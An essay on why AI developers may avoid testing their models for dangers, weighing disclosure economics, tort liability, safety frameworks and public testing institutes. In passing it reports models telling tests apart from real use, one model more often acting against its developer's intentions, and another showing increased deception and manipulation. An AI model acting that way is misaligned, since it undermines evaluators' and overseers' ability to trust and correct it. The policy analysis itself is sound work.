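# Independent public testing of AI models as a remedy for developers' incentive not to test

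## What problem is public testing meant to solve?

Independent public testing means that a government body, and not only the company that built an AI model, checks the model for dangers, such as an ability to help people make weapons. Britain set up a body for this purpose in 2023, and the United States has one too. Part of the case for such bodies is that companies have an incentive not to look for dangers in their own products, because finding one is expensive.

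Suppose a developer, meaning a company that trains AI models and decides whether to release them, has finished a new model and plans to launch it next month. Its staff could first spend a few weeks on a trial in which biologists try to plan a weapon with the model's help. No law requires the trial, and no outsider would ever learn whether it took place. If the model is of little use to the biologists, the company has spent some money and gained a reassuring paragraph for its launch documents. If the model is of real use, the company delays the launch or releases a more limited product, and it now holds a document that a court might one day read.

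Developers can skip such a trial. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed the human trials of AI help with weapons that seven developers had run. It found one by Anthropic and none by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with its model Claude and some with only basic internet resources. The list doesn't show why the other six had run no trial, and they may have relied on cheaper tests or thought their models too weak to be worth the trouble.

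### Choosing not to know

Strategic ignorance is choosing not to find something out because knowing it would have unwelcome consequences. It differs from what economists call rational ignorance, which is choosing not to find something out because doing so takes too much effort, as when someone never reads an insurance policy because it would take a whole evening. A developer is strategically ignorant if it would skip a test even if testing took no money or effort, because of what it would have to do about the results.

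The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term "strategic ignorance" more widely. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) studied how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, and argued that ignorance can help institutions command resources and deny liability after a crisis. She told New Humanist that strategic ignorance is an ability to exploit whatever is unknown to gain or keep power. This definition includes unknowns that nobody chose. The narrower sense suits testing better, because a test is a specific way to answer a specific question.

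In experiments, people sometimes choose not to learn how their actions affect others, much as a developer might choose not to test its model. In the standard design, participants choose how to divide money with a stranger and can find out for free what their choice would mean for the stranger. Some decline to find out and then choose more selfishly. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* sets out to explain this pattern. The usual explanation is that they want the selfish option without appearing selfish, even to themselves. A company has less self-image to protect and more money at stake, so the experiments support only the modest point that free information can be unwelcome.

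The legal idea of wilful blindness is narrower still. According to *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), it applies when a firm is aware that something is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. One example is a senior manager who tells the compliance team to run no new checks until the next scheduled audit. A developer that never commissioned a weapons trial may have given no such order and had no strong suspicion, so much strategic ignorance would probably fall outside the doctrine.

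### What it is easily confused with

Some companies learn that their product is dangerous and keep selling it. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the makers of the painkiller OxyContin learned of the addiction risk from clinical trials and went on marketing the drug aggressively. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to guide, notes that AI developers also keep much of what they learn from internal tests to themselves. Concealed results can still come out through court cases, staff who talk to the press or laws that require disclosure, but none of these can reveal the results of a test that a company never ran.

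Testing badly is a different problem from not testing, and much of it is honest. A trial may have too few participants, or the questions may have become too easy for newer models. In September 2026 outside reviewers examined Anthropic's judgement that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not stand in for expert weapons researchers. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, they urged the company to develop new tests, enlarge its trials with human participants and bring in independent assessors. On that evidence Anthropic was not ignorant by choice, since it had tested the model and drew the criticism because it had published. The distinction is less clear when a company picks a weak test because it is weak. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off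 early so that a launch can go ahead. When managers narrow a test for that reason, it is a form of strategic ignorance, even though the company has a record of testing.

Sometimes nobody can find out what a model will do, even if they want to. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) note in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when made to reason in steps. OpenAI had not avoided this finding, since nobody had thought of the technique. Bengio and colleagues call the broader problem the evaluation gap. Test results from before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Better science would close this gap, but a government laboratory running the same tests would face the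 same problem.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what each company would do if the test result could never harm it. The strategically ignorant company would run the test, and the secretive one would publish its result. The careless company would still test carelessly, and the company with no good test would still lack one.

### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a test to find dangers in what an AI model can do or tends to do. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or weapons design, from tests of whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully.

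A capability test can take a lot of work. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's technical document for its model Claude Mythos Preview described a trial of whether the model could help people write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic gave biologists who had PhDs but no background in weapons 16 hours to write one. Twelve used a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards against harmful requests, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders then checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the Mythos Preview group had averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. That group averaged 4.3, the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

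The new model did not reach the threshold but was still clearly more helpful than its predecessor. Which result matters more depends on the threshold, which Anthropic chose, along with the task and the size of the groups. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen experts rated the same model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, the level Anthropic had said it would treat as a meaningful signal that a model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

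Having a written protocol is also far from being able to produce a virus in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices attempted the laboratory work itself. Of the 77 participants with AI models, 4 completed the core steps, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did significantly better at only one task, growing cells, and only among participants who stayed for the full study. Those models are well over a year old, so the numbers are a poor guide to current ones. But the trial shows that test results can be good news for a developer, which is one reason some developers test voluntarily.

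### What a bad result costs

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can try to fix the model. Shevlane and colleagues recommend studying why the ability emerged, then changing the data or the training method, or settling for a smaller model. They warn against training the model to score well on the test. A proper fix takes time, so it usually delays the release. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that holds back a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

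The alternative is to release the model with restrictions. Anthropic explained that it added protections against weapons help when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because its tests could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give such help to people with a basic science education. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released models with extra safeguards that year for similar reasons. By September 2026, according to the reviewers of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was treating several of its models as able to give such people significant help with known weapons. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company now sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos 5.2.

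A developer may also have to report its findings to a regulator, other developers or the public. Shevlane and colleagues favour reporting but warn that competitors can learn from the results that a product is coming and rush their own.

Developers' own safety rules can give them a reason to test less. By Bengio and colleagues' count, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically commit a company to taking a certain measure if a model reaches a certain threshold of danger. A company that doesn't want to take the measure can avoid it by not testing thoroughly for the danger. Whether it gains by doing so depends on penalties and on how customers and courts interpret its silence.

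### Four ways to get the search done

Outsiders cannot tell which developers look hard for problems in their own models and which do not. This is a sounder complaint than the claim in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that developers who test their own models are structurally incapable of ensuring safety. That claim understates what developers can find, since Anthropic's own tests led it to restrict Opus 4. There are four broad remedies for the problem.

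| Remedy | Who searches | What it does about the incentive | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law orders the developer to test | The developer | Makes skipping the test a breach of the law | The developer still decides how hard to look |
| A private evaluator tests | An outside company or non-profit | Gives the search to people who do not profit from the launch | The developer can refuse, or set the terms |
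| A public body tests before release | A government organisation | Takes the search away from the developer, if the body can get the model | Some dangers appear only in use |
| A public body watches for harm after release | A government organisation | Makes ignorance a weaker shield, if officials can trace harm to its source | Someone may already have been hurt |

A private evaluator is a company or non-profit outside the developer that tests its models, usually by agreement with the developer, and the need for that agreement is the weak point. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a system that depends on developers taking part voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such tests. Brundage and colleagues still want private auditors at the centre of the system, partly because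 they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise and agility. Several of them work for organisations that do this kind of testing, so they know the problem but also have an interest in how it is solved.

A public testing body is a government organisation that tests products it does not make. The British one is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The American one is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is part of the Commerce Department and was formerly called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. CAISSI's remit covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, so it too needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. It can test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without consent. While still called CAISI,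 it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

When a model is tested matters as much as who tests it. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers planted malicious prompts in AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025, which no test before release could have observed. The non-profit evaluator METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that waiting until release can also be too late, because a powerful model can put the public at risk while only the developer's own staff are using it. It recommends testing earlier in development.

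Does moving testing outside the company remove its incentive not to know, or does the company find other ways to stay ignorant? And what new problems does an outside tester create, particularly a government one that depends on the companies for access to their models?

Food safety is the main comparison because researchers can examine what companies did about their own testing once others could find contamination in their food. A US network of public laboratories called PulseNet began matching bacterial DNA to trace outbreaks of illness to particular companies, whether or not those companies had tested their own food.

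## When does a company gain by not testing?

Whether a company gains by not testing depends on what customers conclude from its silence and on how much courts make it pay. Economists studied customers' conclusions first, and an early result implied that companies shouldn't gain from silence at all.

Suppose sellers' products differ only in how much harm they do, and each seller knows and can prove how much harm its own product does. The safest seller publishes its figure because customers will then pay more. Customers now know that every silent seller's product is more harmful than that one, so they offer less for those products. The safest of the silent sellers then gains by publishing too, and so on until customers can identify the worst seller by its silence. Economists call this unravelling. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, trace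 it to a 1981 model by the economist Sanford Grossman. If it held in practice, customers would learn about dangers without help from the law.

### Silence when nobody knows who has tested

Unravelling requires every seller to know how dangerous its product is. Polinsky and Shavell drop that assumption. In their model, a company learns how harmful its product is only if it pays for a test, and customers can't see whether it has tested. A company that discloses nothing may have found something bad or may never have looked, so customers assume its product is worse than average but not the worst.

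An invented example shows how much this helps companies hide bad results. Harm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so an untested product has an expected harm of 50, and half of all companies test. Customers have to guess the harm of a silent company's product, and the guess that is right on average is about 59. A company that tested and found a harm of 90 therefore keeps quiet, and customers assume its product has a harm of 59. Bad results become harder to hide as more companies test. If nine companies in ten tested, the right guess would be about 76, and if they all tested, it would be 100 and unravelling would return.

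A company that really hasn't tested would like to prove it, since customers would then assume 50 instead of 59. Polinsky and Shavell assume it can't, because no private auditor could establish that a company doesn't know something. They think the state has a better chance, since it can demand documents and question people under oath.

### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Requiring companies to publish whatever they find may lead them to test less. Without this rule, a company can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so testing carries little risk. The rule makes testing riskier because the company has to publish bad results too. It also makes not testing safer. Customers know that a company with a result would have published it, so they take silence to mean that there was no test, and they assume average harm.

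Suppose a company's profit is (200 − h)², where h is the harm customers expect from its product. Profit takes this form in Polinsky and Shavell's model when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Suppose also that the harms are the same as before and that half of companies test when there is no duty to test.

| | Average profit if it tests | Profit if it does not | What testing is worth |
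|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | 25,523 | 20,000 | 5,523 |
| Duty to disclose | 23,333 | 22,500 | 833 |

The duty lowers the profit of companies that test and raises the profit of those that don't. Any company whose test costs between 833 and 5,523 stops testing when the duty takes effect.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that the duty always lowers the value of testing in their model, but not that it leaves people worse off. The duty lets customers learn about the worst products that companies have tested, but companies test less and publish fewer favorable results than they would without it. Either arrangement can leave people better off, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for which one does. They also point out that the duty would have no such drawback if officials could make every company run the right tests, but officials seldom know enough to do that. American rules,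 for example, required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if the law makes disclosure mandatory. In the simplest case, testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, a test can only help the seller, who can always hide the result. Customers therefore assume that every seller has tested and take silence as a sign of a bad result, which pushes sellers to disclose. If the law requires sellers to disclose any results they have, a seller can skip the test and stay silent, and customers will believe that it has nothing to disclose.

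But less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that raises the value of what is being sold from mere foreknowledge, which can help one side get a better price without making anything more useful. He concludes that sellers gather too much information when they can keep it to themselves, and that requiring them to disclose it is desirable. A later article, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, shows that this requirement no longer gives the best outcome if owners already know more than buyers before investigating. AI developers surely do, because they have built their models and used them for some time before release. A test for dangerous abilities also provides more than foreknowledge, because the developer can fix the problems it finds.

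For AI, the bigger limitation of this theory is that it concerns harm to customers. Customers pay less for a product they suspect may hurt them, so a company that stays silent about safety loses money. But if a model helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will not be its customers. Someone who wants help with accounts has little reason to pay less for a model that carries this risk. Much of the financial pressure to test for such dangers would therefore have to come from the law.

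### How the law treats knowledge

The relevant law is mainly tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. American courts don't limit liability to dangers a company actually knew about, so a company can't rely on avoiding tests to escape liability. But knowledge can increase what it owes, because courts can add punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, when a company consciously disregarded a serious risk.

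Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the prospect of lawsuits strengthens an incentive not to test that market pressure already creates for AI developers. Although test results can help a company show that it was careful, they can also help a plaintiff show that the product causes the harm and that the company was aware of the danger.

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a company must pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Not knowing about a danger is then a weaker defence, because a court can decide that a careful company would have tested and so should have known, even if nobody in the industry tests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owners were at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because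 a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. However, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of negligence. Skipping a test therefore becomes riskier as more competitors run it.

The plaintiff must also show that the missing test would have prevented the injury. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this may be difficult with AI, because nobody can trace the cause through a model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. There is little case law on general-purpose AI models, so it isn't clear how far judges will relax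 the requirement for a test that never took place.

Courts usually excuse a company for harm that it could not have foreseen, but this probably gives AI developers little added reason not to test. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that many experts, and the developers themselves, already warn in public about serious misuse. A developer that had skipped its own tests would therefore find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen such misuse.

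Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this removes the problem with disclosure. Customers know they will be compensated for harm, so test results don't affect what they will pay. The company gains from testing because it learns what its product will really cost and can price it accordingly. Ramakrishnan considers strict liability at most a partial solution, because juries could still award more against a company that knew of the danger. Plaintiffs also no longer have to prove carelessness, so evidence that the product caused the harm becomes even more damaging to the company.

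Makers of toxic chemicals have long had an incentive not to test. Someone who sues over an illness after exposure to a chemical has to show that the chemical can cause it. The claim may fail if nobody has studied the chemical, and the manufacturer is often best placed to do so. Ramakrishnan cites Wendy Wagner's 1997 article *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* on the perverse incentives this requirement creates.

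With AI, the harder question may be which model was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank login is stolen using a model and who never learns that AI played any part. If an attacker downloads an open-weight model, the victims will struggle to show which model it was, whereas a model that runs on the developer's own systems can leave a log of its use. A developer could therefore reduce its legal exposure by releasing a model's weights, even though that is the riskier form of release.

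### A worked example

Whether a company gains by not testing therefore depends largely on the chance that someone will trace a harm to its source. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a fault, and a released fault does $400 million of harm. A test costs $2 million and always finds the fault, and a fix costs $30 million. A company that knowingly releases the fault pays the full $400 million. A company that didn't know about the fault pays only if someone attributes the harm to it, which happens with chance *a*.

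A company that tests spends 2, and one time in five it finds the fault. It then pays 30 for the fix, since releasing the fault would cost it 400. Its expected cost is

2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8.

A company that doesn't test has an expected cost of

0.2 × *a* × 400 = 80*a*.

The company gains by not testing when 80*a* is less than 8, that is, when *a* is below 10%. If *a* is 5%, it saves 4. Society bears an expected harm of 80, which the company could have prevented for 8.

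Some of this refusal is due to the price of the test rather than strategic ignorance. Even if the test were free, the company would lose 6 on average by testing, and it would still refuse when *a* was below 7.5%. When *a* is between 7.5% and 10%, the company refuses only because of the test's price.

The company refuses a free test only because of the rule that a company that knows of a fault must pay in full. If knowing made no difference to what it paid, a free test could never hurt it, because it could ignore the result. The punishment that stops companies from selling products they know are dangerous therefore also gives them a reason not to find out. But removing that punishment wouldn't make anyone safer. With *a* below 7.5%, the company would run the free test, find the fault and release the model anyway, because its expected payment of 400*a* would be less than the 30 for a fix.

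The example so far uses a form of strict liability, under which a company that did not test pays whenever someone traces the harm. Under other rules, it may avoid paying even then. For negligence, the table uses an assumed 50% chance that a court decides the company should have tested.

| The company pays for | Expected cost of not testing | Ignorance pays if *a* is |
|---|---|---|
| Only faults it knew about | 0 | Anything |
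| Faults it knew about or should have found (negligence) | 40*a* | Below 20% |
| All faults (strict liability) | 80*a* | Below 10% |

Testing is also less attractive to the company because fixes can fail. If, under strict liability, one fix in ten doesn't work and the company's own records then make it certain to pay the full 400, the expected cost of testing rises to 2 + 0.2 × (30 + 0.1 × 400), which is 16. The company then saves money by not testing whenever *a* is below 20%. If a jury tripled the award because the company had known of the fault, the threshold would rise to 40%. Yet the test would still be well worth running for society, because it would prevent most of the expected harm of 80.

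### When the company cannot pay

The example also assumes that the company has 400 to lose. If its assets are only 100, not testing costs it at most 0.2 × *a* × 100, or 20*a*, and it gains by not testing whenever *a* is below 40%. If its assets are below 40, it gains by not testing even if someone is certain to trace the harm.

This matters for AI because some of the feared harms would cost more than any developer could pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. It can spend $10 million to cut the chance to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so the three options cost it about $60 million, $75 million and $205 million on average, and it picks the cheapest precautions. If the whole damage is counted, the averages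 are about $2 billion, $1.05 billion and $400 million, so society would want the most expensive ones. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule works better, because a developer that takes more care improves its chance of owing nothing.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study a related problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a developer has a new AI product with unknown side effects on the public. It can release the product to everyone at once or try it first on a small group to reveal its side effects. The developer collects the product's whole benefit as revenue but suffers the harm only as one person among many. They prove that the developer will run the trial only if the expected harm to itself alone exceeds all its revenue. Society would want a trial as soon as the expected harm to everyone together exceeds the benefit. When the expected harm falls between those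 two thresholds, the developer releases the product untested.

Making the developer pay for all the harm removes the gap. But if its liability is limited to its revenue, the developer disregards the worst outcomes and is again too willing to release without a trial. Combining liability with a mandatory trial comes close to the ideal, provided the trial is short compared with how long the product will be used.

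In this model, a trial costs developers some early sales, but what they learn from it is always useful to them, so they have no reason to fear the results. They test too little only because most of the harm falls on other people. A real developer might have this reason to skip a test as well as the legal ones.

In a revised version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) add that developers may be more optimistic than everyone else. Making them pay for harm then no longer works, even if they can afford it, because they don't expect to cause much. The same happens in the worked example if the company believes the chance of a fault is 5% rather than 20%. It then expects testing to cost 3.5 and not testing to cost 20*a*, so it skips the test whenever *a* is below 17.5%.

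The best policy in the revised model is for a regulator to decide whether a product needs a trial, how large the trial may be, and whether the product can then go on sale. A larger trial is more likely to reveal side effects but also exposes more people to them, and developers tend to choose trials that are too large. This policy works even when developers can't pay for the harm they cause. But the argument for it assumes that society's view of the risk is correct and that the regulator shares it. If the optimistic developers were right, the policy would hold back useful products.

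### What pushes companies to test anyway

Companies have other reasons to test, and the simplest is that they want a product that works. In the worked example, suppose the company also learns something from the test that is worth 6 in improving its model. The net cost of testing is then only 2, and the company gains by not testing only if *a* is below 2.5%. If what it learns is worth 8 or more, it always tests. Tests of whether a model writes good code or gives rude answers probably fall into this group. A test of whether novices can plan a weapon with the model's help reveals much less about what customers want.

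Business customers add some pressure on developers to make their models safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a developer that sells access to competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its AI in a chatbot and lose business if the chatbot gives bad legal advice. Competition generally makes these companies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer itself may spend too little, because its customers keep part of the gain from added safety. Tsoy studies spending on safer models, not on tests, and leaves out catastrophes, so the result is evidence of little beyond pressure to fix everyday errors.

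Insurers and lenders may also reward a company that looks for problems. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI developers would gain from documenting their safety work. They draw on research into nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough records can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. This evidence is professional opinion rather than a measurement of what operators saved. Kierans and colleagues also cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry formally complied with the rules but habitually overlooked uncomfortable knowledge.

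Lawsuits can also make testing worthwhile. Ramakrishnan describes a suit against OpenAI over the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbot. The plaintiffs allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. Both sides evidently expect a jury to care about the testing. Ramakrishnan adds that under a negligence standard, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection against ruin, but that the lawyer can't make this argument under strict liability.

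He also warns against treating AI companies as purely selfish, or as much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. Even a selfish company cares about its reputation, and he cites studies that found litigation deters companies more by damaging their reputations than through the money they lose in court. A company can damage its reputation by publishing an alarming test result or by admitting in court that it never tested, but it is likely to have to make that admission only after someone has traced a harm to it.

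## Do AI developers in fact avoid testing?

If developers gain by not testing, we should expect some of them to skip tests. Outsiders rarely see a developer decide whether to run a test. They mainly see the safety report, often called a system card or model card, in which a developer describes its tests of a new model and the results. Most of the evidence that developers avoid testing therefore consists of reports that are missing, late or narrow.

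### Missing reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not published a safety report for it, which critics saw as a broken promise to the US government. In July 2025, xAI also released Grok 4 without a safety report. According to Nolan (2025), xAI claimed it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

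OpenAI's omissions are narrower. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.4 for difficult tasks, with a safety report that covered only the standard version. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI had explained that the Pro version ran the same underlying model with more computing power, so the standard version's results were a good guide. It still ran its biology tests on GPT-5 Pro, because GPT-5 was close to a danger threshold. Critics can fairly object that the extra computing power raises scores on some tests, but OpenAI had a reason for skipping tests other than fear of the results.

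A missing report can mean that the developer ran no tests, ran them and hid the results, or launched the model before finishing the report. Nobody outside Google or xAI can easily tell which happened in 2025.

The same problem affects AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey in which developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of independence. The other developers may have relied on tests of the underlying model, but the lead researcher, Leon Staufer, notes that some dangerous behaviour comes from an agent's tools, memory and planning.

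### Scored comparisons

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The method may explain part of the fall, since Wan and colleagues changed many of the criteria and had to gather the information themselves for six companies.

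The index is weak evidence that companies avoid testing. They were most secretive about their training data, computing power and how people use their models, but they usually disclosed some tests for dangers. Outsiders couldn't easily check those tests because companies gave too little detail to repeat them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) deals with testing more directly. Seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators. They used evidence that the institute had collected by 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the developers answered. On the six indicators about testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each received an F. The institute also listed which dangers each developer had reported testing its main model for.

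| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speeding up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deception and other misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manipulating people | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |

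"No" means only that the institute found no details of a test. Z.ai, for example, had apparently tested its model GLM-5 for safety but published nothing about the tests. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. These views could affect the grades more than they affect the list of tests, because anyone can compare the list with the developers' documents. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, which outsiders can examine and whose users can add their own safety controls.

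None of the nine developers reported a controlled trial of whether its main model helped people make weapons. This is weaker evidence that developers avoid testing than it seems. Anthropic had run such trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview but not on Opus 4.7, which scored lower than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's biology tests. Google DeepMind cited a laboratory trial that an outside group had run with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had not mentioned a trial since GPT-5, but it already applied its stronger biology safeguards to its main model, GPT-5.5. A trial would probably have changed OpenAI's decisions only if it showed that the model had reached the next level of danger.

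### Narrow and hurried tests

A developer can test its model and still learn very little. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat an evaluation as a set of tests ordered by how severe a danger each can detect. The estimate of how dangerous a model is equals the most severe danger that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high. If the tests have the same sensitivity *r* at every level of severity, the chance of failing to notice that a model has passed a danger threshold is

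e^(−*rd*),

where *d* is how far past the threshold the model is. Suppose *r* and *d* are both 1. The developer then misses the danger 37% of the time. If it runs fewer or weaker tests and halves *r*, it misses the danger 61% of the time, and it still has a safety report to publish. Bova and his co-authors warn that competition could discourage strong evaluations as long as testing is voluntary, though their model doesn't measure whether this has happened.

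Some evidence suggests that testing time has shrunk. In July 2026, outside testers told Axios that they were getting less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and usage limits ruled out large tests. Developers might impose such conditions because they fear the results, or simply because they are rushing to launch.

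Tests of models that only the developer's own staff use are harder to find. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. That reflects badly on OpenAI, but the other eight developers did not say how outside testing fitted in with internal use.

### How a safety policy can discourage testing

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, bars the company from releasing a model it rates as "high" risk until safeguards are in place. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to receive this rating for hacking (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company responded by training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a weaker model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic, but some paying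 customers would get answers from an older model. If OpenAI had never tested for hacking, it might have had no rating and none of these duties.

The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, argued that under OpenAI's policy, a high rating for hacking also required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

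On this reading, the duty depends on a second finding, which a developer without a good test of independence might never make. OpenAI later wrote that it did "not currently have evidence" that GPT-5.5 had enough independence to cause certain harms inside the company. A developer could write the same sentence whether it had looked hard for evidence or barely looked. OpenAI did look, by testing GPT-5.5 for deception and having an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, do so as well.

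A safety policy discourages testing only if the developer expects to obey it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims that developers usually put releasing a model ahead of their safety commitments when the two conflict. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain levels of danger. Under a weaker pledge, a bad result restricts the developer less, so it has less reason to avoid the test. The public also gains less from the test, because the developer is less likely to act on a bad result.

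A better-designed policy requires safeguards whenever a developer is in doubt about whether its model is dangerous, so the developer can't avoid them by skipping the test. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Opus 4.7 even though it found it hard to be confident whether the model had passed its threshold for help with known weapons. Meta rated its model Muse Spark as high risk before safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. Under such a policy, however, the developer still decides for itself when it is in doubt.

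Every reported test in the table came from the five developers with published safety policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The four developers without policies reported none. If safety policies were the main reason developers avoided tests, we would expect the opposite pattern. Companies that worry about these dangers probably both write policies and run tests, so the policies may not cause the testing. But any incentive the policies create to avoid tests is evidently too weak to stop the testing.

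### Bad news that developers published

Developers also publish findings that embarrass them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the high rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly more likely than earlier models to act against its developer's intentions. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the company's warning level for hacking. Even xAI, which received a D-, published figures showing that deception and manipulation had increased in Grok 4.1.

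By November 2026, staff at the leading developers knew enough about their unreleased models to be alarmed by them, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that six days after that article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. These reports fit poorly with the idea that developers prefer not to know what their models can do, and point instead to the risk that the public doesn't find out.

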